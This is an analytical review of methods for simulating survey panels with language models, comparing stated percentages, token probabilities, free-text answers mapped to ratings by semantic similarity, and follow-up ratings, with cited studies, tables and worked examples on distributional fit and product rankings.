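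A weighted score is still one number per text, so it restores fine differences in ranking more than it restores spread. To resemble a population, a panel has to keep each respondent's full set of probabilities and average them across respondents.

### Asking the model to state the probabilities

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced verbalized distributions to survey simulation. In this method, the model writes a percentage for every response option, and the researcher uses these percentages directly.

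Suppose a model states these distributions for two synthetic respondents:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 5% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| Respondent B | 0% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 2.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 40% | 27.5% |

If each gave only one answer, both could answer "4", and the panel would have no variance. The averaged distribution has a mean of 3.8 and an SD of 1.0. Its KS similarity with the first section's example is about .91, compared with .64 for two 4s.

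Meister and colleagues first tested the method on a biased coin. They told the models how often the coin came up heads, so the right answer was in the prompt. The token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly off. When the models stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips in a row, they came much closer.

The researchers then asked five models for the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women. The questions came from two collections of opinion polls and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table gives the average distance from the human distribution, again as the share of answers that would have to change to match it. An even spread over the options had a distance of .363.

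| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | .226 | .325 | – |
| GPT-4 | .229 | .278 | .550 |
| Llama 3 70B | .244 | .328 | .495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .291 | .318 | .455 |

The token probabilities were worse than an even spread, mainly because the models concentrated them on one or two options. Making GPT-4's probabilities less concentrated, which is equivalent to raising the temperature, cut its distance from .550 to .273, so they contained useful information in an exaggerated form. The same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B (.495 to .469).

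These results support a modified version of the view. The models could describe a distribution of opinion fairly well, but the probabilities used to sample their answers did not match that description. Repeating a question many times therefore won't necessarily recover what a single answer leaves out, as Suchecki and Florès also found with GPT-5-mini.

Good descriptions of a group's opinions also have limits. Crowd workers who guessed the same groups' opinions scored .250 on the two datasets where people did the task, and GPT-4 scored .204. Meister and colleagues remark that nobody would base a survey on participants' guesses about other people.

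### Eight methods on the same surveys

Meister and colleagues did not test free-text answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared them with the other methods using 32 million simulated answers. They tested ten open-weight models (counting two Qwen models twice each, with and without reasoning) on four political surveys. Three surveys covered vote choice in the American election of 2016 and the German elections of 2017 and 2025. In the fourth, the only one with Likert ratings, American adults answered seven questions about social and cultural change, each with five response options. The researchers simulated 500 of these participants.

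Three of the eight methods read token probabilities. In another three, the model chooses an option, reasons briefly before choosing, or states a percentage for each option, depending on the method. In the last two, the model writes freely and then converts the text into either one option or a set of percentages. Choosing an option corresponds to a direct rating, and converting text into one option corresponds to a follow-up rating.

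The researchers averaged the answers within groups, such as women or people from one state, and measured how far each group's distribution was from the human one. For the Likert questions they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two distributions match. They then used a regression to estimate each method's effect on that distance, allowing for differences between models and between ways of presenting the options. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an overlapping team, analysed the same simulations with a distance that ignores how far the probability moves.

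The table shows both sets of estimates for the Likert questions. Negative numbers mean that a method came closer to people's answers than the reference method did. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Method | Compared with first-token probabilities (Wasserstein) | Compared with choosing an option (share of answers to move) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | −.016* | −.168* |
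| Brief reasoning, then one option | −.010* | −.084* |
| Free text, then percentages | −.006 | −.082* |
| Free text, then one option | −.001 | −.051* |
| First-token probabilities | reference | −.049* |
| Token probabilities after "My answer is" | +.002 | −.082* |
| Token probabilities, valid options only | +.008 | −.005 |
| Choosing an option | +.012* | reference |

Stated percentages did best on both measures. Free text followed by classification showed no apparent improvement over token probabilities (first column), but it did improve on choosing an option (second column), which was worse than token probabilities. For the regression's reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, choosing an option gave a distance of .503. Stated percentages would reduce this by about a third, and free text followed by classification by about a tenth.

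The ranking changes when the goal is to predict individuals. On the Likert questions, the best match to individual answers came from brief reasoning followed by a choice, and the second best from free text followed by classification. Stated percentages did little better than token probabilities. The best-guess argument implies this, since a method that spreads probability realistically needn't be good at predicting one person's answer.

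Kreutner and colleagues found that, on the German vote of 2025, free text followed by percentages reduced the distance by .037 compared with choosing an option, while stated percentages alone had no significant effect (−.013). The results of that survey are unlikely to have been in the models' training data, so writing first may help when a model cannot recall the answer. But one election is weak evidence, and parties don't form a scale with a midpoint or a favourable end. On the American vote, stated percentages reliably improved on choosing an option, but neither free-text method did.

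Two features of the test limit what it implies for SSR. Ahnert and colleagues tested no method that uses embeddings. They also told the models to act as political scientists predicting people's responses, so the free text may have resembled an analyst's forecast more than a voter's own reaction. SSR depends on such reactions, and it might have done better than the two free-text methods in the table.

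The result for computing time is clearer. Generating free-text answers took orders of magnitude longer than choosing an option. This probably matters little for a few hundred short answers to a product idea, but it does matter in a simulation with millions of answers.

### Probabilities that are hidden or wrong

Token probabilities performed poorly in most of Ahnert and colleagues' tests. On the German votes, first-token probabilities were .147 and .194 further from people's answers than direct choices were. They also depended heavily on how the options were presented. The researchers reversed the options or labelled them with letters, then measured how well the larger models' answers agreed with one another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was .27 for first-token probabilities and .74 for direct choices.

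This is consistent with the good results from text scoring, because ranking advertisements doesn't require accurate probabilities. Probabilities that are far too concentrated can still produce the right ranking if they lean slightly further up the scale for the more negative advertisements. Reproducing an electorate requires the sizes of the probabilities to be right.

Many companies' interfaces also limit access to these probabilities. When Licht and colleagues repeated their scoring with GPT-4o, the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens. For more than 90% of the texts, at least one point on the scale was missing from that list. If a model reasons before answering, any probabilities read afterwards may already have narrowed, as they did after written explanations in Wang and colleagues' tests. Suchecki and Florès could not set a temperature for GPT-5-mini, since OpenAI's GPT-5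 reasoning models don't allow it.

Stated percentages avoid these obstacles, but they depend on the wording of the request. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites work by Kim and Kang showing that a model's stated confidence varies with how researchers elicit it. It also notes that the method needs changes for questions that allow several answers, because the probabilities then need not add up to 100%.

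A full distribution can also be too favourable. The book survey is the closest of these tests to a product survey, since it asked how likely people were to read each book. Among real Democrats, 33% of answers were "very unlikely" and 12% "very likely". When Meister and colleagues had models simulate Democrats, the figures were 13% and 25%. The simulated answers covered the whole scale, so keeping only one answer can't explain the error. Adding the human distributions for five similar questions to the prompt greatly reduced the error, but a company testing a new kind of product may not have such data.

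Nor do these tests show whether stated percentages can rank products, which realistic distributions alone don't guarantee.

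## Whether the gain comes from the text or from the mapping

In free-text elicitation, the model writes an opinion without being asked for a rating, and a separate procedure, the mapping, converts that opinion into scale points. If asking for a number causes the distortion, most of the improvement should come from having the model write text instead. But if the model's opinions are themselves too uniform, the text won't contain a realistic distribution, and only the mapping can produce one.

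The personal-care study allows a rough test because follow-up rating and SSR start from the same texts, so any difference between their scores comes from the mapping. The difference between direct and follow-up ratings comes from the text and any effect of the second rater.

### Splitting the improvement

The table splits the change from direct rating to SSR in Maier and colleagues' four main runs into these two steps.

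| Model and material | KS similarity: direct to follow-up | KS similarity: follow-up to SSR | Attainment: direct to follow-up | Attainment: follow-up to SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | +.46 | +.16 | +3.0 points | +5.5 points |
| GPT-4o, text only | +.28 | +.20 | −20.4 | +13.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | +.20 | +.21 | +11.9 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | +.17 | +.18 | +6.0 | −0.5 |

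In GPT-4o's run with images, KS similarity rose from .26 to .88, and about three-quarters of this well-known gain came without SSR. With Gemini, the share was about half.

Writing out an opinion doesn't explain all of the gain from the first step, though. The second rater's instructions included examples of the kinds of statement that lead to each rating, and Maier and colleagues found these examples necessary to avoid the narrow distributions they had seen with direct ratings. So writing an opinion first was not enough to keep the model's ratings from clustering. Either the opinions were very similar, or the second rater, like the first, tended not to use the whole scale.

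The study didn't test a direct rater with the same examples. Examples improved the scoring of clock drawings more than other prompt changes did, so they might have widened the spread of direct ratings too. The closest test in the study nudged direct raters toward the top of the scale, which raised KS similarity slightly but made the product rankings worse. A nudge gives the model much less information than a set of examples does, so this result doesn't show how much of the first step is due to the text.

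Because SSR and follow-up ratings use the same texts, comparing them helps show where information was lost. When GPT-4o read product descriptions without images, follow-up ratings ranked the products much worse than direct ratings did. SSR recovered 13 of the 20 lost points from the same answers, so most of the loss came from the follow-up rating of the text. When the question was how relevant a product was, SSR lost information instead. It reached only 82% of the human–human correlation, compared with 91% for follow-up ratings, although its KS similarity was better (.81 against .62). Leaving chance aside, the text contained at least as much information about the ranking as the better of the two methods recovered.

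In other surveys, writing before answering helped little or not at all. In Ahnert and colleagues' simulations, having models answer in free text and then classifying each answer into one option reduced the distance from human answers by only about a tenth. In *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered as the participants in a Korean experiment on instant noodles. Averaged over models and questions, the correlation with people's answers across promotions was .76 when the models answered at once, .72 when they reasoned freely first and .69 when they followed a set structure of reasoning. Reasoning first also moved the distributions of answers further from the human ones. Reasoning toward an answer differs from reacting to a product, but these results show that writing more before giving a number doesn't always help.

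### A panel that writes one sentence

An earlier example showed that SSR can make a panel of identical answers look realistic. A simpler case, also with invented numbers, shows how much of a good score can come from the mapping alone. Suppose every synthetic respondent writes the same enthusiastic sentence, and its similarity to the anchors rises in equal steps: .40, .45, .50, .55 and .60. SSR turns these similarities into probabilities of 0, .1, .2, .3 and .4, and equal steps of any other size would give the same probabilities.

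This distribution has a mean of 4.0 and an SD of 1.0, the same as the invented human distribution in the first section. The largest gap between their cumulative shares is .05, so the KS similarity is .95.

The next table compares this with other ways of rating the same panel.

| Treatment of the identical answers | Shares for points 1 to 5 | Mean | SD | KS similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up rater gives each a "5" | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.0 | 0 | .36 |
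| Follow-up rater gives each a "4" | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 0 | .64 |
| SSR with T = 0.5 | 0, .03, .13, .30, .53 | 4.33 | .83 | .83 |
| SSR with T = 1 | 0, .10, .20, .30, .40 | 4.0 | 1.0 | .95 |
| SSR with T = 2 | 0, .16, .23, .28, .33 | 3.77 | 1.07 | .86 |
| Even spread, ignoring the text | .20 each | 3.0 | 1.41 | .65 |

In all six rows, the respondents agree completely with one another. The follow-up ratings reflect this agreement but score badly. SSR scores well even though its spread obscures the agreement. All of its variance here is within respondents, as defined in the first section, and none is between them. The even spread, which needs no model, scores slightly better than a panel of "4"s.

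The fit also depends on the coincidence that the formula gives enthusiastic text a mean of 4.0 (SD 1.0) and people's ratings in the personal-care surveys also averaged 4.0. If the product were a favourite that 70% of people rated "5", 25% "4" and 5% "3", SSR would still give the same enthusiastic sentence a mean of 4.0, and its KS similarity would be .70. A follow-up rater that gave every answer a "5" would also score .70, so SSR would have no advantage.

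Direct ratings could benefit from similar treatment. If every direct rating is "3", the KS similarity with the invented human distribution is .25. If a researcher replaces each "3" with probabilities of .25, .50 and .25 for points 2, 3 and 4, the similarity doubles to .50 without any free-text answers.

The real runs without personas resemble the one-sentence panel, since SSR gave Gemini's answers almost the same average for every product and still scored .91. In the three runs without personas, SSR scored .24 to .34 higher than follow-up rating, a bigger gain than in any run with personas.

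### The same distribution for every product

A company with past surveys could skip the language model, pool all its earlier human answers, and predict the resulting distribution for every new product. This fixed prediction can't rank the products, but it is the baseline any method must beat on distributional similarity, because a method that can't beat it has captured nothing about the shape of the answers to a particular product.

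The baseline is hard to beat when products differ little. Averages in the personal-care surveys had an SD of only .2, while individual ratings within a survey vary far more. For example, a product with a human average of 4.2, one SD above the mean, and shares of .02, .03, .13, .37 and .45 for ratings 1 to 5 would have a KS similarity of .91 with the invented distribution, which averages 4.0. A product with an average of 3.8 and shares of .04, .08, .21, .38 and .29 would score .92.

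Maier and colleagues did not report this baseline, but Gemini's no-persona run with images closely approximates it and scored higher than any SSR run with personas. The pooled human distribution should score about as high or higher. On this measure alone, adding personas and taking the product into account made the results worse.

Personas earn their place through the rankings, on which a fixed distribution scores zero. Whether better rankings also mean better forecasts of each product's average is a separate matter. Guessing 4.0 every time would miss the human averages by about .2. For GPT-4o's SSR ratings of images, the published mean, SDs and correlation give a rough estimate of the average squared error:

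(4.0 − 3.77)² + .31² + .2² − 2 × .72 × .31 × .2 ≈ .10

The typical error is the square root, about .3, so the constant guess does better. Adding .23 to every SSR average would reduce the error to about .2, the same as the constant guess. Also halving the differences between products would reduce it to about .14. The SSR ratings therefore contain useful information about the products, but a company needs human data to put them on the right scale.

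Moon and colleagues tested language models against a fixed distribution. Their data came from 52 Koreans in their twenties, who in 2010 considered 12 promotions for three brands of noodles. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs. The dataset is unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

On the number of packs, no model beat the baseline, which was the pooled human distribution. The baseline's average distance from people's answers was .641, against 1.467 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini's averages correlated .77 with people's across the promotions, while the baseline's correlation is zero by construction because it is the same for every promotion. On brand choice, five of the ten models beat the baseline, and the best had a distance of .014 against the baseline's .074. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that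 the promotions changed people's answers only modestly, which makes a fixed distribution an especially strong baseline. A fixed distribution is also especially strong for 57 personal-care products, because nearly all of them average close to 4.

None of these models used SSR, so the noodle data can't show how well SSR would have done. A company with its own surveys could run a more direct check by swapping the synthetic respondents' written answers between products before applying SSR. If KS similarity hardly fell, that similarity would mainly reflect the general shape of people's ratings rather than their opinions of each product.

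### How accurately SSR reads an answer

SSR might also score higher than follow-up rating because it converts text answers to ratings more accurately. Eduardo Vera Pichardo tested this in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, using 69 short texts written by a person. The texts covered eight subjects, including satisfaction, trust and purchase intent, and each had a reference rating from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each method gave exactly that rating.

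| Method | Exact matches | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as rater | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o as rater | 80–83% | 100% |
| SSR with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 77% | 100% |
| SSR with Voyage 3.5-lite, another embedding model | 65–67% | 91% |

The language models also saw the survey question, which SSR did not, but removing it raised their accuracy to 90% and 86%, so they were better at turning a text into a number even without it. If the same holds for answers about toothpaste, SSR's distributions are more realistic because it spreads each answer over several scale points, not because it converts answers to numbers more accurately.

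One person set all 69 reference ratings and judged about 14 of them arguable. The study also used a sharper version of SSR. It rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1, giving ŝ(r), then makes each probability proportional to e^(ŝ(r)/τ), with τ at .15 or .2 in the main tests, and rounds the mean to a whole number. With τ = .2, the enthusiastic sentence from the calculation above would get probabilities of .005, .017, .059, .205 and .715. Their mean is 4.6, which rounds to 5, while the original formula gives 4.0. The study's accuracy figures therefore don't necessarily apply to the original formula.

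Accuracy varied greatly by subject. With the Voyage embeddings it was 90% for satisfaction and 88% for purchase intent, but 44% for trust and 33% for importance. Each subject had only 8 to 10 texts, so these percentages are rough. Switching to OpenAI's embeddings raised accuracy on ease of use from 56% to 100% but left importance at 33%, which suggests that the anchors for importance were the problem. Purchase intent, which the original study measured, seems to be one of the easier subjects for SSR. Trust, which Maier and colleagues name as a possible extension, may be harder.

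The wording of the anchors mattered more than any other setting in a pilot with 17 of the texts. The first anchors were formal, such as "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor." Vera Pichardo replaced them with livelier descriptions of being frustrated and angry, or impressed and delighted, and exact matches rose from 9 texts (53%) to 14 (82%). Even if the new anchors corrected five ratings and made no correct ones wrong, a sign test would give p = .06, so the pilot is weak evidence for the size of the effect. A plausible explanation for the gain is that the lively anchors were easier to tell apart, since their average cosine similarity with one another was .82, compared with .89 for the formal ones. Adding the survey question to every anchor made them more alike again and cut accuracy from 82% to 65%.

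Research on embeddings suggests why the mapping is so sensitive. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) compared sentences from film reviews using eleven embedding models. Pairs with the same sentiment were on average only .003 to .064 more similar than pairs with opposite sentiments. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same vectors identified the sentiment with up to 91% accuracy. The vectors contain information about sentiment, but it accounts for only 2.4% to 6.7% of their variation in the four models with reported figures, and cosine similarity gives it no special weight.

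Moghadasi did not test SSR, which has an advantage over this comparison because its anchors all concern the same subject and subtracting the lowest similarity removes much of what they share. The remaining differences are small, though, and incidental wording could easily affect them as much as the opinion does. For instance, an answer that contains "somewhat" may move toward whichever anchor also contains it.

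The size of a similarity is also hard to interpret. Tacheny (2026) reports in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that each embedding model's similarities fall within their own narrow range. SSR corrects for linear differences between models. If one model's similarities equal a + b × s, where s is another model's similarity and b is positive, the subtraction removes a and the division removes b. A curved relationship between the models would remain. Tacheny fits increasing curves to sentence pairs that people have rated, so that a given score means about the same thing across models. Without a calibration like this, nobody knows whether equal steps in cosine similarity correspond to equal steps in purchase intent.

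### Error variance and rating variance

Vera Pichardo also suspected that a model might be a biased judge of its own writing. To test this, Pichardo had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers in the styles of five personas, with each answer meant to express a given rating. Claude, GPT-4o and SSR then rated the answers.

| Rater | Exact matches | Average error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, which wrote the texts | 73% | −.23 | .21 |
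| GPT-4o | 75% | −.15 | .23 |
| SSR | 50% | +.08 | .87 |

Claude rated its own texts about as well as GPT-4o rated them, and the two models gave the same rating 86% of the time. This is reassuring for follow-up ratings, where the same model also writes the text and rates it.

The study's figures don't support its main conclusion, that language models show fourfold "variance compression" when they rate text and so make ratings look more precise than they are. The variances of .21 and .87 are variances of the error, meaning the rating minus the intended rating, and a small error variance doesn't show that the ratings are compressed. A rater who was always right would have an error variance of zero, but the ratings would vary as much as the intended ones. If the intended ratings were evenly spread from 1 to 5, a rater who answered "3" every time would have an error variance of 2.0, larger than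 either reported figure, even though the ratings didn't vary.

The smaller variance therefore shows that the language models were more accurate, which fits their higher share of exact matches. The earlier comparison, in which model ratings had about a quarter of the variance of SSR ratings, applies only to errors, so it is not evidence that follow-up ratings vary too little. If anything, the study found compression in SSR, whose errors showed regression to the mean, while the model raters had almost no bias at the ends of the scale.

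SSR had the smallest average error, and errors that cancel out matter less when a company only needs a panel's average. But the benchmark is the rating that Claude was told to express, and Claude may not have expressed it strongly enough. Both language models rated the texts slightly less favourably than intended, and no human readers checked whether those ratings were right. SSR also matched the intended rating more often than Claude did on purchase intent (70% against 57%) and on likelihood (57% against 53%). With 40 texts per subject, the difference on purchase intent is five texts, but it is still a reason not to assume that model raters are always more accurate than SSR on the kind of answer that Maier and colleagues collected.

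### Anchors tuned on the test surveys

Maier and colleagues tuned their anchors by hand on the same surveys they used to test SSR, which probably inflates the KS similarities more than the ranking results. For GPT-4o's answers to images, the single anchor set that ranked the products best had a KS similarity of .82. For the same texts, averaging all six sets raised it to .88. That difference of .06 is more than a third of the gap between follow-up rating and SSR in the same run.

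A fairer test would apply the researchers' LightGBM design to SSR, adjusting the anchors on 28 surveys, freezing them and scoring SSR on the other 29. Instead, the researchers compared the two methods using SSR anchors fitted to all 57 surveys, so only LightGBM was tested on surveys that had not been used to build it.

New surveys would be better still. Independent tests remain scarce. The Nuremberg soft-drink test used a modified SSR, and its ratings were still too favourable. Vera Pichardo had no human survey answers for comparison. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) review the evidence on synthetic consumer panels. Their overview of failures cites only the original study for SSR, including its warning about subgroups. They group SSR with prompt engineering as methods that can improve predictions but offer no statistical guarantee about the conclusions.

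Tigre and Souto also distinguish two errors that a better-looking distribution can hide. A panel may contain the wrong mix of customers, or it may give the wrong answers for the customers it contains. Reweighting can repair the mix if the panel includes enough of each kind of customer. Correcting the answers requires real people's answers to the same question. SSR uses no human answers when it rates a new product, so we can't tell from its ratings whether a young urban shopper likes the product as much as the text suggests.

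### Whether the spread represents real ambiguity

SSR's defenders can reply that the spread preserves the ambiguity that Maier and colleagues see in written answers, and so is not artificial. About one in five of the 69 texts could plausibly have had a different rating, which supports this reply.

But those disagreements are usually between neighbouring points. If half of all readers would call an answer a 4 and half a 5, the variance is .25. SSR gives the enthusiastic sentence in the illustration a variance of 1.0, four times as much, and a 30% chance of being a 3 or lower. Few readers would be that unsure about an enthusiastic sentence. Researchers could test this by having 50 people rate the same written answer and comparing their ratings with SSR's probabilities for it.

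A better defence is that the spread represents differences between people rather than between readings of the text. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the persona attributes left about 81% of the variance in people's answers unexplained. A synthetic respondent who represents everyone with a given profile should therefore have a wide distribution of ratings. SSR produces one, while follow-up rating produces a single digit.

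The width of an SSR distribution comes from the embeddings and the formula, and neither depends on how much real respondents disagree. Suppose one toothpaste gets a 4 from nearly everyone, while another gets a 5 from people who like strong mint and a 2 from people who dislike it. If the synthetic respondents write mildly favourable answers about both, SSR will give the two products similar distributions. To reproduce the split, some of the synthetic respondents would have to write that they dislike strong mint.

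## Whether a written answer and a rating measure the same thing

A method that converts text into ratings without error can still give the wrong rating if the writer left out the reason for their rating. Comments from real people show how often this happens, because the same people can also give ratings.

### Baseball fans' comments and ratings

*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used 9,961 surveys from people who attended games of five Major League Baseball teams in spring 2025. Each fan rated the overall experience from 0 to 10. The next question repeated that number and asked why the fan had chosen it. OpenAI's GPT models then read only the comment and predicted the rating. This is the same task as a follow-up rating, except that a person wrote the text.

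The researchers compared two prompts. In the baseline prompt, they asked the model only for the rating the fan would give. In the customised prompt, they told it to rely on the comment's explicit overall verdict if there was one, to weigh positives against negatives otherwise, and not to subtract much for a minor complaint in a positive comment.

| Prompt and model | Exact matches | Within one point | Average size of error | Average error |
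|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Customised, GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| Customised, GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |
| Customised, GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |

The share within one point is less impressive than it looks, because about half of the fans gave a 9 or a 10. A program that ignored the comments and always guessed 9 would have come within one point for 65% of fans. But its average miss would have been 1.96 points, compared with 1.22 for the best configuration. The predictions also correlated about .82 with the ratings, so the comments contain a lot of information about how fans rated.

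Random variation doesn't explain the misses. In Hong, Potteiger and Zapata's earlier *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave a comment the same rating in 87% of repeat comparisons and almost never differed by more than a point. Also, when the best configuration missed by two points or more, its rating was too low 86% of the time.

Accuracy depended much more on the comment than on the prompt or the model. With the customised prompt, GPT-4.1 came within one point of the fan's rating for 86% of comments that contained only positive keywords and 44% of those that contained only negative ones. The share within one point was 93% for fans who gave a 10 but only 34% for those who gave a 6. Longer comments didn't improve accuracy, as the share was 71% for comments under 500 characters and 60% for those of 1,000 to 1,999.

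### Salient incidents and negative wording

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the low predictions. The first is that people rate the whole day but explain the rating by describing incidents that stood out, often because something went wrong. The rating also reflects things few people think to mention, such as a comfortable seat or years of loyalty to the team. One fan separated the two by writing "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2". The survey recorded a 10 and the model predicted a 2.

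The researchers call a high rating with a negative comment "fragile satisfaction". For example, a fan who gave a 10 wrote that they arrived two hours early for a promotional jersey but didn't get one because they had the wrong ticket type. The model predicted a 3. The name implies that such fans are close to giving a lower rating, but the researchers didn't follow them to find out.

They call the reverse, a low rating with a warm comment, "unexpressed loyalty." One fan gave a 1 but praised the game and the way staff had handled a rain delay, and the model predicted a 9. The name doesn't fit a rating of 1 well. The example is also weak evidence that comments leave out information, because the fan went on to complain about free tickets they had been told to expect. That complaint was probably the reason for the low rating, and the model gave it too little weight.

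The second explanation is that models overweight negative wording. In the reviews they learn from, negative words usually accompany low ratings, so a single complaint can pull a prediction down too far. The customised prompt was meant to counter this, and it reduced the average error from −0.96 to −0.83. The share of predictions within one point rose by about three percentage points for comments with only positive keywords, two for those with only negative ones, and not at all for comments with both. Hong and colleagues argue that this pattern shows the prompt correcting the bias, but it is weak support, because overweighting negative wording should distort predictions most for mixed comments.

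A better test would be to have people read the same comments and guess the ratings. If they also guessed almost a point too low, the main problem would be information missing from the comments. If they guessed correctly, the models would be misreading the comments. Without that test, we can't say how much of the error comes from each cause.

The choice of model accounts for some of it. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 predicted a 10 for 68% of the fans who gave a 10, while GPT-4.1 mini did so for only 12%. The smaller model underused the top of the scale, much as other models did when they scored clock drawings.

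For some purposes the errors matter little. Of the fans the best configuration placed in the most satisfied group, 94% belonged there, though it found only 77% of that group. It found 94% of the dissatisfied fans, but 43% of those it labeled dissatisfied had given a higher rating. Hong and colleagues consider some of these false alarms useful because the comments describe problems that a team could fix. All three researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose text-analysis platform ran the predictions, so they have an interest in treating the gap between predictions and ratings as information rather than error.

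The study suggests that free-text elicitation might produce lower ratings than a survey, even with an accurate rater, if synthetic respondents write the way these fans do. GPT-4.1's average error would be 0.33 to 0.38 points when rescaled from a range of ten points to a range of four. SSR ratings in the personal-care study were lower than people's by a similar amount, 0.2 to 0.5 points.

That similarity may be a coincidence. The fans were explaining a rating they had already given, while the synthetic consumers were saying how likely they were to buy the product. A statement of likelihood is an overall verdict, so it should omit less of what decides the rating. Researchers who plan to convert text into ratings should therefore ask for the judgement the scale measures, not only the reasons behind it.

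### Whether survey ratings are the right target

Maier and colleagues attribute their lower and more widely spread averages to reduced positivity bias, and cite the synthetic consumers' frank criticism as further evidence. The baseball comments weaken that evidence, since fans who gave a 10 complained too. People's comments can be harsher than their ratings, so a synthetic consumer that comments harshly isn't necessarily less biased than a person.

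The fair comparison is with people's own comments on the same products. The personal-care surveys collected some by asking participants what they liked and disliked. Many replies were as short as "It's good", but the researchers could still convert them into ratings with the same method. If the results were also lower and more spread out than the ratings those people gave, the difference would come from using text and would not show that synthetic consumers are more candid.

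Agreement with the survey can't settle the question, because KS similarity falls below 1 whenever a panel's ratings are distributed differently from people's, even if people's ratings are biased. Suppose that the survey shares are .03, .05, .17, .39 and .36, as in the example used throughout, but that an unbiased measure of the same people would give .10, .15, .25, .30 and .20. The true average would then be 3.35 instead of 4.0. A panel that reproduced the unbiased shares would have a KS similarity of only .75, while a panel that copied the bias would score 1. A researcher who uses the survey as the standard of accuracy therefore can't also claim that departing from it is an improvement.

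The rankings don't show whether people overrate products either. If people overrated every product by half a point, the order and the spread between products would stay the same. Overrating could explain the wider spread of the synthetic averages only if people overrated weak products more than strong ones.

A company could test this with purchase records for products it later launched. It could check whether the synthetic averages predict sales better than the human averages do, or whether adding them to the human averages improves the prediction. A more specific test would look at the products that people rated much higher than the synthetic panel did. If positivity bias explains the gap, these products should sell worse than their human ratings suggest. First purchases match the survey question most closely. Repeat purchases would show whether demand lasts, but they also depend on how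 well the product works, which neither panel could judge from a slide.

Such a test would be difficult because the concepts in the study were hypothetical, and companies mostly launch ideas that did well in testing. Weak ideas, on which the two panels may differ most, would have few sales records. A small trial in an online shop could include some of them.

The runs without personas are also evidence against the positivity explanation, because their SSR averages were close to the human average of 4.0. The lower ratings therefore depend on the prompt, and some personas may have pushed them too low. Maier and colleagues report that GPT-4o reacted very strongly to one description of a tight budget, possibly because it included the words "in danger". Such an overreaction would lower the average, but it wouldn't make the panel predict sales better.

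### Forced choices and open answers

When a model reports its own attitudes, there is no human rating to reproduce, but researchers can still compare the answers it picks from a list with those it writes freely. The finding that these differ goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), which used the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models, ten used prompts designed to make the model pick an answer.

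Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models the four options without insisting that they choose one. Four never chose one, a fifth did so only once, and the model that chose most often did so only 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't count as a choice, 63% argued for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% were refusals. When models were forced to choose, "agree" therefore often replaced a more balanced answer.

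Forced answers were also unstable. When the researchers changed a few words in the question, such as asking for the model's "thoughts" instead of its "view", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions. The models' answers also changed in a more realistic open-ended setting.

A model can present both sides of an issue in free text, but converting the text into a scale point discards this. SSR would turn a balanced essay into an ordinary-looking distribution, which a reader could mistake for indifference or a weak opinion.

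Researchers disagree about how the formats differ. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which forced choices became more random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural effects became stronger without a fixed list of answers, and in a third, the two formats gave fairly consistent results.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, compared ratings with free-text answers while testing for "ideological mimicry", a shift toward the political position that a question implies. They asked ten models about ten political topics, using pairs of questions. Some pairs differed only in loaded wording, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others started from assumptions that favoured opposite sides. The models answered either on a five-point scale or in free text, which three judge models then scored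 on the same scale.

The table shows the difference, in scale points, between a model's answers to the two versions. Positive numbers mean the answers moved toward the side the question favoured.

| Difference between versions | Models | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | Seven open-weight | +0.51 to +1.55 | +0.27 to +0.92 |
| | Three closed | +0.16 to +1.01 | +0.25 to +0.36 |
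| Loaded assumptions | Seven open-weight | +0.37 to +1.26 | +1.02 to +2.21 |
| | Three closed | +0.34 to +0.92 | +0.70 to +1.79 |

Free text reduced the effect of loaded wording for nine of the ten models but increased the effect of loaded assumptions for eight. One possible reason for the increase is that a model writing freely can discuss an assumption and build on it. The questions about assumptions were also constructed differently in the two formats, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format.

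Changing the wording alone made the open-weight models switch sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. This suggests that free text is more stable, but the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scored it. Across repeated runs of the same question, however, multiple-choice answers generally varied less than free-text answers.

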